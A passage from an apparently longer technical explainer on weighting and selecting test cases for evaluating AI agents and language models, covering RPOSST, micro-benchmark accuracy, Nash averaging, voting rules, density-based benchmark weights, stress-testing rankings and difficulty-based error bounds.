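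Over all six pairs of policy and target weights, the largest loss drops from 0.18 to 0.10. The worst pair is now L with equal weights, because the small test scores L too low. If a later round draws that pair, the adversary will probably keep it, and some weight will return to the slow opponent. The best weights for these two opponents are 0.35 and 0.65, which give a largest loss of 0.09.

The program tunes weights in this way for every set of m test cases and then chooses among the sets. In the example, the largest loss under the best weights is 0.127 for the slow and medium opponents and 0.20 for the medium and fast opponents, so the slow and fast opponents make the best test. When the game uses random draws, the program can only estimate the losses, so it uses a procedure called Successive Rejects, which keeps sampling and drops the set that looks worst at each stage. The CVaR version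 calculates the losses exactly and returns the best test from any round.

This search is practical only for small tests. A pool of 46 opponents contains 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, but about four billion sets of ten. Developers who want a larger test can add test cases in stages, though the result may be less accurate.

Morrill and colleagues also describe a variant that picks new test cases at random each time someone uses the test. The adversary must act without knowing which cases will come up, so the test-builder can achieve a lower expected loss. But two policies might then face different opponents, and their scores would not be comparable. The researchers therefore focus on fixed test cases.

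### What the theorem guarantees

The optimality theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the average loss of the test the program returns, under the chosen k-of-N measure, is at most a small margin above the lowest possible for a test of the same size. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. The chance that Successive Rejects picks the wrong set of test cases falls exponentially as it takes more samples. For the CVaR version, the guarantee holds with certainty, given the matrix A.

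The theorem does not guarantee that the best small test is accurate. If no two opponents can represent the other 44, the program will return a test that is nearly optimal but still poor. Uncertainty about the target weights also limits how accurate the test can be. The designers' two sets of weights give policy L scores of 0.70 and 0.61, but the small test gives it only one score, which must differ from at least one of these by 0.045 or more, whichever opponents the test uses. Once the designers choose one set of weights, developers can refit the small test from the stored matrix without running more races.

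The guarantee extends to a new policy if the tuning policies cover it, meaning that it is a mixture of them. For example, a new policy might drive like J in 30% of races and like L in the rest. The small test's error on this policy is the same mixture of its errors on J and L, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Likewise, if the designers blend the two sets of target weights, the loss for each policy is no larger than the worse of its losses under the original two sets.

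A new policy that outperforms all tuning policies on some test case falls outside this guarantee. Suppose it beats the slow and medium opponents every time and the fast one in 40% of races. Its full score with equal weights is 0.80, but its score on the best small test is 0.35 × 1.00 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.61. The error of 0.19 is more than twice the largest loss on the tuning policies. The small test also can't distinguish the new policy from policy L, which scores 0.61 on it too but has a full score 0.10 lower, because the two differ only against the medium opponent, which the test leaves out.

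### The experiments

Besides Gran Turismo, Morrill and colleagues tried the method on poker and on Racing Arrows, a one-move game they invented to imitate overtaking. In Racing Arrows, a leader and a faster follower secretly choose angles between 0 and π. The leader's speed is 0.8 and the follower's is 1, and each travels a distance equal to its speed times the sine of its angle. The leader blocks the follower and wins if the two angles differ by less than π/10. Otherwise, whoever travels farther wins. In the main experiment, they used 50 policies for each role and built separate tests for leaders and followers.

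The poker data came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where 12 programs played limit Texas hold'em in 2012 and 15 played the no-limit version in 2017. Each pair of programs played the same shuffled decks from both seats, which reduces the role of luck. The researchers scored the Gran Turismo races in two ways. One counted only wins. The other gave both drivers −1 after a collision and left out the built-in drivers, which avoid collisions so well that the penalty would not have affected them.

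In every domain, the researchers hid the results of 20%, 40% or 60% of the policies from RPOSST, built tests of one, two or three cases, and measured the errors on the hidden policies. They repeated this with 100 random choices of hidden policies. They used four sets of target weights, with each test case's weight proportional to exp(−β × its average result) and β set to 0, 1, 2 or 4. At β = 0 the weights are equal, and higher values give more weight to hard cases. For example, a case with an average result of 0.2 gets 1.8 times the weight of a case with 0.8 when β = 1, and 11 times when β = 4.

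RPOSST minimised the average loss over the worst 1% of pairs, each made up of a tuning policy and a set of weights, with all pairs equally likely. This was close to minimising the worst-case loss. With a fifth of the Gran Turismo policies hidden, about 37 tuning policies and four sets of weights make about 148 pairs, so the worst pair counts for about two thirds of the average and the second worst for the rest. In the poker data, each pair has a probability above 2%, so only the worst pair counts.

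The researchers compared RPOSST with five simpler methods, most of which weighted the chosen test cases equally. The table shows which two opponents each method picked most often in Gran Turismo when only wins counted and a fifth of the policies were hidden.

| Method | What it minimises | Most frequent pair of opponents | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPOSST | Worst 1% of errors, with tuned weights | 16 and 41 | 90 |
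| Minimax uniform | Worst error over policies and target weights | 16 and 41 | 40 |
| Iterative minimax | The same, adding one opponent at a time | 32 and 39 | 87 |
| Minimax over policies | Worst error over policies, with equal target weights | 16 and 40 | 92 |
| Minimax over target weights | Worst error over target weights, averaged over policies | 6 and 43 | 4 |
| Miniaverage uniform | Average error over both | 12 and 37 | 5 |

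A stable choice makes scores easier to reproduce, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. The method that guarded only against the worst policy was slightly more consistent than RPOSST and tended to select a different pair.

RPOSST was at least about as accurate as the best of the other methods in every domain. Its lead was clearest in the 2017 poker data and in Gran Turismo with only wins counted, where it had noticeably lower errors on the four hardest combinations of hidden policy and target weights. The researchers attribute the poker result to RPOSST's ability to use unequal weights. In Racing Arrows, equal weights on two well-chosen opponents worked about as well. When collisions counted against both drivers, errors were larger and similar across all the methods.

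Guarding against the worst policy usually helped more than guarding against the worst target weights. This may be partly because all four sets of weights shift weight from easy cases to hard ones. A designer who started to care about staying on the track could need weights unlike any of them. The experiments didn't test such a change, because they used the same four sets to build and evaluate the small tests.

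### Why those two opponents are informative

Opponent 41 wins about half of its races. An opponent that beats every policy, or loses to every policy, adds the same amount to each policy's score, so it can't help rank them. Results against opponent 41 vary widely from policy to policy.

Opponent 16 is weaker. It separates the policies at both ends of the range, because the worst lose even to it and the best almost always beat it. These results help to confirm the noisier ones against opponent 41. Policies 1, 29 and 43 appeared strongest against the two opponents together, and Morrill and colleagues report that the full set of 46 opponents leads to the same conclusion. Policy 1 is a built-in driver in an overpowered car, and the other two are trained policies.

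This agreement is encouraging, but the researchers judged it by eye from colour-coded tables of win rates. They measured error as the gap between a policy's small-test score and its full score, and even a small error can reverse the order of two policies of similar strength. If each small-test score is within e of the full score, only policies whose full scores differ by more than 2e are certain to keep their order.

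Sampling noise adds to the problem, because RPOSST treats the results in the matrix as exact. If a policy wins half its races against every opponent, 20 races against each of the 46 opponents (920 in total) give a score with a standard error of 1.6 points. With two equally weighted opponents and 20 races against each, the standard error is 7.9 points. Developers could use some of the saved time to run 100 races against each of the two, which would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points and still take less than a quarter of the 920 races.

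The hidden policies were also an easy test of generalisation, because the researchers chose them at random from the same population as the tuning policies, and in Gran Turismo most came from the same training run. In a larger version of Racing Arrows, the researchers hid 96% of 500 policies and still found RPOSST among the best methods almost every time. This shows that a test built from 20 policies can work for hundreds of others of the same kind, but not how well it would work for a new generation of stronger drivers.

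### Small benchmarks for stronger language models

Researchers have studied that question directly with language models, which are also expensive to test. Several methods reduce a benchmark to a small weighted subset. They group questions on which earlier models had similar results, keep one question from each group, and weight it by the group's share of the benchmark. The earlier models correspond to the tuning policies. New models are often better than all the earlier ones, so the guarantee for mixtures would not apply.

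In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods of estimating a model's full score from a few questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. In one experiment, they built the estimates from a random three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest. In the other, they built them from the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods when each new model answered 50 questions.

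| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| One question per group, weighted by group size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| GP-IRT, which also models question difficulty | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with a fitted regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression was the best method for similar models and one of the worst for stronger ones. More questions barely helped, and its error was still 11.1 points with 200. A random sample doesn't depend on earlier models, so its error hardly changed between the two experiments. Doubling the random sample to 100 questions cut the error for stronger models to 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50.

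AIPW, or augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat a random sample of the same size on average for stronger models. It starts from a random sample of questions and uses earlier models' results to predict how the new model would do on the rest. It then corrects the prediction by the average error on the questions the new model answered. This correction keeps the estimate from being far off when the earlier models' results are poor predictors. AIPW's error was 12.6% lower than the random sample's with 50 questions, but only 2.3% lower with 200.

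Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, report better results for stronger models. Their method runs six models on the full benchmark and creates artificial models by majority vote among the six. It groups the questions using the results of the real and artificial models, then keeps one question from each group and weights it by the group's size. When the researchers built subsets from models in the lower 75% of the accuracy range and tested them on stronger models, the average error was 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for tinyBenchmarks and 8.7 for Anchor Points, two earlier methods.

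These results come from the method's developers, who didn't compare it with a plain random sample. A random sample of about 150 questions would have an average error of 3.2 points for a model that answers half of all questions correctly. The artificial models cover only the range between the weakest and strongest of the six real ones, so they don't represent a model better than all six.

Developers who only need a ranking may be able to tolerate larger errors, since shared errors cancel. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) studied eight benchmarks of AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks) and found that predictions of the scores got worse for newer agents and for agents with different supporting software, but predictions of the ranking stayed accurate. His method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts solved, which cuts the number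 of tasks by 44% to 70%. This is similar to choosing opponent 41, who wins about half the time. The right tasks will change as agents improve, because next year's agents may all find the current ones easy.

High agreement between two rankings can also hide many errors among close competitors. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that random sets of 15 tasks per benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.932 with the full ranking, and sets of 30 tasks gave 0.976. These subsets covered the same models as the full ranking, so the result is weak evidence of how well such subsets would rank future models. The paper also cautions that agreement with the full ranking doesn't make that ranking valid.

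Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, instead asked how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be for a small subset of questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, no method could do this for models less than 3.5 points apart. When they compared 32 models of similar size using 25 questions, about half of the pairs were too close to rank reliably. With about 250 questions or more, a random sample did roughly as well as the more elaborate methods. They split the models at random, so their results don't cover stronger models either.

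Unequal weights caused part of the trouble with larger subsets. When Yauney and colleagues used Anchor Points to choose 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the 100 questions representing the largest groups carried half the total weight, because those groups contained half of the benchmark. By the effective sample size formula from the previous section, the weighted subset gives no more information than about 360 equally weighted questions.

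A racing team could use a version of the AIPW correction by running each promising new policy against the two chosen opponents and also against a few drawn at random from the other 44. If the policy did much better or worse against the random opponents than the team had predicted from the tuning policies' results, the team would need to run more races before trusting the small test.

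## Atari: equal weights, duplicated tasks and weights set by an adversary

The designers of Gran Turismo 7 could say which opponents mattered to them, but researchers who build general game-playing programs often have nobody to tell them which games matter most. Many of them test their programs on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than fifty Atari video games, and give every game equal weight when they average the results. This can weight skills unequally, because several games may call for almost the same skill, and each of them adds to the weight of that skill.

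*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect with invented scores like these for three policies. The fourth task is a minor variant of the third.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of first three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| Policy Q | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
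| Policy R | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

P comes first on three tasks and last on four, although the extra task measures nothing new.

A short formula shows how many copies it takes to reverse an order. Suppose one policy leads another by D on average over n tasks, but trails by d on one of them. With c exact copies of that task added, the lead becomes

(nD − cd) / (n + c),

which is negative as soon as c is greater than nD/d. P leads R by 2 points over three tasks and trails by 23 on task 3, so a single copy is more than enough. In a suite of 54 games, a lead of 0.02 would survive one copy of a game on which the leader trails by 0.6, but not two.

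Tasks that look different can test the same skill, which can bias the scores without anyone intending it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that people can detect this bias only after the results are in.

### A cloned player

When the test cases are opponents, as in the racing game, a copied policy has the same effect as a copied task. Balduzzi and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player beats one rival 99% of the time and loses to the other 99% of the time. They convert each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so an even match is 0, a 99% win rate is +4.6 and a 1% win rate is −4.6. Then they add an identical copy of Paper.

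| | vs Rock | vs Scissors | vs Paper | vs second Paper | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Scissors | −4.6 | 0 | +4.6 | +4.6 | 0 | +1.15 |
| Paper | +4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second Paper also averages 0. Scissors now appears to be the best player only because there are two copies of Paper, which it beats. Its average log-odds correspond to a 76% win rate.

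Elo ratings, which chess players and some AI leaderboards use, are essentially equal-weight averages of log-odds, so they have the same weakness. It can appear even when there is no cycle of players who each tend to beat the next. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the strongest of three players beats the weakest 90% of the time. With ten copies of the middle player in the pool, Elo predicts that the strongest player will beat the weakest only about 63% of the time.

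### Choosing weights by playing a game

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which takes the weights from a Nash equilibrium of a game. For policies that play each other, the game has two sides, and each chooses a mixture of players, such as half Rock and half Paper. One side's payoff is the expected log-odds of its mixture beating the other's, and the other side's payoff is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its mixture alone. In rock-paper-scissors, each side then gives every player a third of the weight, because the opposing side could exploit any other mixture.

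With two Papers, the equilibrium still gives Paper a third of the weight in total, but the two copies can divide that third in any way, so there are infinitely many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p, which increases as the weight is spread more evenly. Each Paper therefore gets a sixth. The score of Scissors is then −4.6/3 + 4.6/6 + 4.6/6 = 0, and every other player also scores 0. They prove that adding copies does not change the scores in any game.

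For policies tested on tasks, one side chooses a mixture of policies and wants a high score, while the other chooses a mixture of tasks and wants a low one. The second side's mixture provides the weights for the test score. In the notation of the earlier sections, the weights are those that achieve

min over w of max over π of S_w(π).

In other words, the adversary chooses the weights that make the best policy's score as low as possible. (The adversary in RPOSST instead looked for policies and target weights on which a small test was inaccurate.)

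For P, Q and R on the first three tasks, the solution puts 0.70 of the weight on task 1, 0.30 on task 3 and none on task 2. P and R both score 85.06, and Q scores 85.00. More weight on task 3 would raise R's score, and more on either of the other tasks would raise P's. The near-copy of task 3 is slightly easier than the original for the equilibrium mixture of P and R, so it gets no weight and adding it changes nothing. An exact copy would share the 0.30 equally with the original, so the result no longer depends on how many times task 3 is listed.

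However, task 2 no longer counts in the comparison, even though P beats R by 19 points on it. The tie between P and R also comes from the method, because any two policies in the equilibrium mixture must have the same score. Otherwise, the policy side would drop the lower-scoring one.

The weights can also jump when the results barely change. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, player A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and A and C are almost evenly matched. If C has a slight edge over A, those two each get about half the weight and B scores 0. If A has the slight edge instead, it gets all the weight and B's score falls to about −1.5.

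### Twenty agents on 54 games

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 policies, which Atari researchers usually call agents, on 54 Atari games. Most of the agents were learning systems, but they also included a human player and baselines that acted at random or did nothing. Atari games award points on very different scales, so the researchers rescaled each game's results to run from 0 to 1. They solved the Nash averaging game with a standard program that returns one equilibrium, which is not necessarily the one with the greatest entropy.

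| Game | Weight | Average rescaled result of the 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 0.318 | 0.370 |
| Centipede | 0.287 | 0.146 |
| Private Eye | 0.215 | 0.079 |
| Asterix | 0.133 | 0.166 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| The other 49 games | 0 | |

These weights give an effective sample size of about four equally weighted games. The human scored 0.354 under them and tied for first with four learning systems. With equal weights, the human had averaged 0.470, far behind the best system's 0.755.

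Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that AI systems had probably not yet surpassed humans at Atari. In their view, the systems looked superhuman because the suite contained many games they did well on and few that tested specifically human skills. Developers who train towards a suite's average could also make their systems look superhuman, even if the games were chosen fairly.

The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an adversary chose the weights that produce it and there is no evidence that they match what anyone wants from a game-playing program. It also covers only the systems available in 2018. *Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark* (Badia et al., 2020) describes a newer one.

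### How the choice of agents changes the weights

Lanctot and colleagues tested Nash averaging on eight learning systems from an earlier paper, again with 54 games. Then they added a human and a random player.

| | Eight learning systems | With a human and a random player |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any weight | Assault 0.36, Boxing 0.29, Breakout 0.26, Venture 0.09 | Montezuma's Revenge 0.40, Breakout 0.39, Gopher 0.17, Asterix 0.03 |
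| Tied for first | A3C, Dist-DQN, Rainbow, Duel | A3C, Dist-DQN, Rainbow, human |
| Their score | 0.389 | 0.425 |

Only Breakout has weight in both columns, and Duel loses its share of first place, although its play did not change. Under Nash averaging, adding copies of existing agents does not change the ranking, but adding a new agent can. A new agent can change which games are hard for the group as a whole. It can also change the lowest or highest score on a game, and therefore how scores on that game are rescaled. Lanctot and colleagues note that without rescaling, all the weight would go to Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000.

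Weights set by the adversary can also erase a broad lead. AgentBench tests language models on eight kinds of task that require them to act, such as using a database or shopping on a website. GPT-4 came first on all of them except web shopping. When Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to the results, web shopping got 86.5% of the weight and household tasks got the rest, so GPT-4 only tied for first with GPT-3.5-turbo.

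Users cannot correct the weights, either. With a plain average, someone who thinks a task is twice as important as the others can list it twice, but Nash averaging cancels the effect of the copy. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "removes control from the user" and that users may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

In the driving example from the first section, the higher of the two policies' scores is lowest when all the weight is on fog, so Nash averaging would compare the policies on fog alone. Fog accounts for 2% of drives for the operator in the dry region. A cautious operator might still want to prepare for an unfavourable mix of weather, but could limit the adversary to mixes that are plausible in that region.

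### A test of the rankings

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, January 2026) compared 16 ways of ranking agents when results arrive a few at a time. It used published results for eight agents, including a human and a random player, on 57 Atari games. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method received one simulated score from each of two agents on the same game and updated its ranking. The table gives the average error over all rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

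| Method | Error on the top three | Error on the full order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet Optimization (the best method) | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Elo, refitted to all results so far | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Nash averaging | 0.241 | 0.106 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.242 | 0.260 |

The error on the full order is the share of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order. Eight agents make 28 pairs. In a typical round, the equal-weight average got about seven pairs wrong and Nash averaging got about three wrong. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which adjusts ratings to agree with as many head-to-head comparisons as possible, got fewer than one wrong.

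But these errors depend on what counts as the correct ranking. Nobody knows the true order of the eight agents, so the researchers used the order that agreed best with the 57 single-game rankings. This favours methods that count how often one agent beats another. An average also reflects the size of the differences in score, so some of its "error" comes from using a different definition of a good agent.

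The researchers also ran simulations in which they set the true order themselves and all tasks used the same scale. Equal-weight averaging was one of the best methods in these simulations, and Nash averaging was the worst. When most tasks roughly agreed with the true order, equal-weight averaging had an error of 0.003 on the top three, compared with 0.124 for Nash averaging. The adversary in Nash averaging tended to give more weight to tasks whose rankings could be far from the true one.

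### Letting the tasks vote

The main alternative in the 2023 paper by Lanctot and colleagues is to treat each task as a voter. Each task's ballot ranks the agents by their results on that task, and a voting rule combines the ballots. Points from Skiing and Breakout therefore don't need to be put on a common scale. Users can also give more votes to the tasks they think matter more.

The researchers favour a rule called maximal lotteries. It also solves a zero-sum game, but both sides choose agents. The payoff for agent x against agent y is the number of tasks on which x does better, minus the number on which y does better. An agent that beats every other by this count wins outright. If no agent does, the equilibrium divides the probability among several, for example three that beat each other in a cycle. Removing the winners and solving the game again gives the next places in the ranking.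 Every task affects the payoffs, so the adversary cannot drop any of them.

Nine voting rules ranked the eight learning systems similarly. All nine put Rainbow first, and only A3C moved relative to the others, ranging from second to fifth. Adding the human and the random player barely changed the order of the original eight. No two of the 54 games ranked the eight systems identically, so judged by these rankings, no game was an exact duplicate of another.

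Duplicated tasks can still change the result under voting. Maximal lotteries give the same result when someone adds copies of an agent, but a copied task counts as another voter. In the example with P, Q and R, P beats each of the others by two tasks to one. Adding the near-copy of task 3 ties every pair at two tasks each, and a second copy would make R the winner. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because a method that ignored copied tasks would leave users no way to give a task more weight.

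Votes also discard the size of each difference. Suppose 60% of an operator's drives are on dry roads, 10% in rain and 30% in fog, and each condition's vote is weighted by its share. Policy A does better on dry roads and policy B in rain and fog, so A wins the vote by 60% to 40%. However, A would complete 76% of its drives without a fault and B 81.5%, because B's advantage in fog is much larger than A's on dry roads. An operator who wants the fewest faults should therefore use the scores. Votes make more sense when the sizes of the differences mean little, as they may when each game awards points differently.

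Majority votes can also contradict each other. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, treating each measure, such as accuracy or speed, as a voter. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

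Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another model can then change the order of two that were already there. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude-3-Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects. They searched many combinations for both problems, so these figures show how often a problem can arise within a subject, not how often a typical ranking has one. The rates could also differ when tasks are the voters.

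Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule that accepts all possible ballots can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one voter all the power, and order any two candidates using only the voters' preferences between those two. Maximal lotteries fall outside the theorem because they return probabilities instead of a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues look for benchmarks whose ballots are similar enough for majority voting to work. One sufficient condition is that the models can be placed in a line so that, for each measure, models rank lower the farther they are on either side of the top-ranked model. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

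A weighted average with fixed weights and units uses the sizes of the differences between scores, which ballots don't record, so it avoids both cycles and reversals caused by other candidates. It loses this advantage if testers rescale each task by the best and worst results among the entrants, as the Atari studies did.

### Sharing weight among similar benchmarks

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, deal with duplication without an adversary, by giving less weight to benchmarks that resemble many others. They use a language model to convert a short description of each benchmark into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions are close together. The similarity of two benchmarks at distance d is

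k(d) = exp(−d² / 2h²),

where h controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. For each benchmark, they add up its similarities to all benchmarks, including a similarity of 1 to itself, and make its weight proportional to 1 divided by this sum. Five identical benchmarks that resemble no others each get a fifth of a normal share, so together they count as one. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 each get two thirds of a share, so the second adds only a third to the total.

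Lin and Lin applied the method to 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 versions of language models on 148 benchmarks. Only about a tenth of the possible pairs of version and benchmark had a score. To compare models tested on different benchmarks, they fitted a curve for each benchmark relating its scores to a common scale of ability.

They then added four copies of each of eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time, and measured how many places models moved in the ranking on average. When only some models had scores on the copies, they averaged the results over several patterns of missing scores.

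| Share of the original scores repeated in each copy | Average movement, equal weights | Average movement, density weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.95 places | 0.63 places |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |

With full copies, density weights cut the average movement by about two thirds, although one model still moved 44 places. When the copies' descriptions were reworded, the average rose to 0.96 places, still about half the average under equal weights. Models moved 5.9 places under a plain average of standardised scores, without the fitted curves.

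The advantage disappears at 25% because the weights assume that every model has a score for every copy. If a model has a score for the original benchmark but not its four copies, that group gets only a fifth of its intended weight. Lin and Lin corrected this by calculating the sums separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it had scores. The average movement at 25% then fell to 0.15 places. The correction also helped when outside organisations had repeated 13 of the benchmarks. The repeats raised those benchmarks' share of the weight from 33.8% to 44.1% with equal weights, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% with the corrected weights.

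Neither version clearly predicted rankings on held-back benchmarks better than equal weights did, so the evidence supports stability but not greater accuracy. Benchmarks with similar descriptions may also test different skills, and Lin and Lin did not verify that the ones they downweighted were redundant. Even if they were, there may be many of them because many people need the skill they test. A company that uses language models mainly for programming has no reason to give programming tests less weight just because there are many of them.

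### Searching for weights that reverse a result

An adversary can be more useful for checking a ranking than for producing one. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) search for task weights that reduce or reverse the winner's lead. Because trying enough weightings will almost always turn up one that does this by chance, they test the finding on tasks not used in the search.

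The procedure divides the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set. On the discovery set, the researchers choose a winner and search for the weighting rule that most weakens its lead. A rule gives each task a score s_i based only on features known before a run, such as the length of the request, the tools it needs or the permissions it involves. The task's weight is s_i / Σ s_j. Because a rule uses only these features, it cannot select tasks directly by whether the winner failed on them, and it can be applied unchanged to new tasks.

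The researchers reject rules that move the weights too far from equal or rely on too few tasks. They also repeat the search on random resamples of the discovery set to see whether it keeps finding a similar rule. Then they fix the rule, apply it to the confirmation set and compare the same policies again. The margin of error allows for all the claims that they planned to test. Each claim ends with one of five verdicts:

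- confirmed
- not confirmed, which does not mean that the policies are equally good
- no acceptable rule found on the discovery set
- too little support for the rule on the confirmation set
- no verdict, because the rule was too unstable

Xu and colleagues tried this with 80 tasks from τ-bench, which tests language models that use tools and talk to a simulated user. They compared three ways of organising a model's work: a simple loop of reasoning and acting, a version with planning and verification, and a version that asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each model attempted every task twice with each version, for 480 runs per model.

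With Qwen3-8B, the planning version did best on the discovery set, beating the simple loop by 3.75 percentage points, or three more successes out of 80 runs each. The two tied on the confirmation set. Of ten planned claims, the researchers failed to confirm two and gave no verdict on the other eight. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, also produced no confirmed claims, and its best version on the discovery set was the one that asks for approval. The stability of the rules never exceeded 0.37 for Qwen3-8B or 0.27 for Qwen2.5-7B, below the 0.60 the researchers had required.

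These results are not evidence that any version's lead holds up under other weights, because the tests had very little power. In simulations with an effective sample size of 20 after reweighting, they detected a ten-point reversal 3.9% of the time with 40 confirmation tasks and 4.4% with 80. With 200 tasks and an effective sample size of 100, they detected it 40% of the time. In a separate simulation with 200 tasks and a planted weakness, the procedure found and confirmed the weakness in 65% of trials, with false alarms in under 2%.

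A larger test would increase statistical power, but the search can only reweight the kinds of task already in the test. Xu and colleagues say their method does not cover missing tasks or arbitrary deployment traffic.

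## Language-model benchmarks: weights hidden in question difficulty

Most language-model benchmarks are sets of questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Each question counts equally, but benchmarks rarely have equal numbers of easy and hard questions. If 80 of 100 questions are easy, the easy ones carry 80% of the weight, whether or not anyone intended that. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues work out how far this hidden weighting can distort a comparison between two models, and they measure it in 25 benchmarks.

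### Putting questions on a scale

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions from the results of those who answered them. In its one-parameter form, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model answers correctly half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The following table applies the formula to two invented models.

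| | Easy (b = −1) | Medium (b = 1) | Hard (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Model with ability 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Gap in points | 7 | 23 | 15 |

With equal numbers of the three kinds of question, the stronger model leads by 15.1 points. If 80% of the questions are easy and the other two kinds make up 10% each, its lead is only 9.6 points.

In practice nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program estimates both together from a table of results. Sun and colleagues prefer this to simple failure rates because difficulty should depend on how capable the models are that fail a question. The one-parameter form doesn't fully achieve that. If every model attempts every question equally often, two questions with the same total number of correct answers get the same difficulty, whichever models solved them. The order of the questions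 is then the same as with failure rates, and the theory only changes the spacing between them. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers add a correction for guessing, so this equivalence is no longer exact.)

### From difficulty to a bound on the error

The researchers rescale the difficulties in each benchmark so that the easiest question is at 0 and the hardest at 1. They then compare the benchmark's mix of difficulties with a target mix, which ideally reflects what the models will face in use. Their mismatch measure, M, is the average distance that the questions would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other, using the shortest possible moves. Mathematicians call it the 1-Wasserstein distance. If the target is an even spread of n questions, it is simple to calculate. Sort the questions by difficulty z, match them in order with the evenly spaced points (i − ½)/n,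 and average the distances:

M = (1/n) Σ |z_i − (i − ½)/n|.

Let D_w be the score gap between two models on the benchmark and D_p the gap under the target mix. If the gap changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then

|D_w − D_p| ≤ L × M.

Moving a question by a distance x changes the gap on it by at most L × x. Averaging over all the questions proves the bound, so a true gap larger than L × M can't change sign on the benchmark.

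In this invented example, a benchmark has 100 questions at five levels of difficulty, and the target has the same number at each level.

| Difficulty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Benchmark score | Score with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the benchmark | 40 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 | | |
| Model A | 88% | 74% | 60% | 46% | 32% | 72.6% | 60% |
| Model B | 82% | 72% | 62% | 52% | 42% | 71.0% | 62% |
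| A minus B, in points | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 | −10 | 1.6 | −2.0 |

A leads on the benchmark, but B leads under the target mix. The gap changes by 4 points for every 0.2 of difficulty, so L is 0.2. Evening out the number of questions at each difficulty would move the questions by 0.18 on average, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, or 3.6 points. B's true lead is only 2 points, so an error within the bound can reverse the ranking. The actual error equals the bound because the gap changes at a constant rate and all the moves are towards harder questions. The general bound on the error in a gap, from the earlier section on wrong weights, would give 4.8 points because it doesn't account for the gap changing gradually.

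The size of the error depends on L as well as M, and L varies from one pair of models to another. The one-parameter formula limits L only loosely. Under that formula, the gap can change by at most 0.25 per unit of unscaled difficulty, so L is at most 1.5 on a benchmark that spans six units. With a mismatch of 0.16, the error could then be as large as 24 points.

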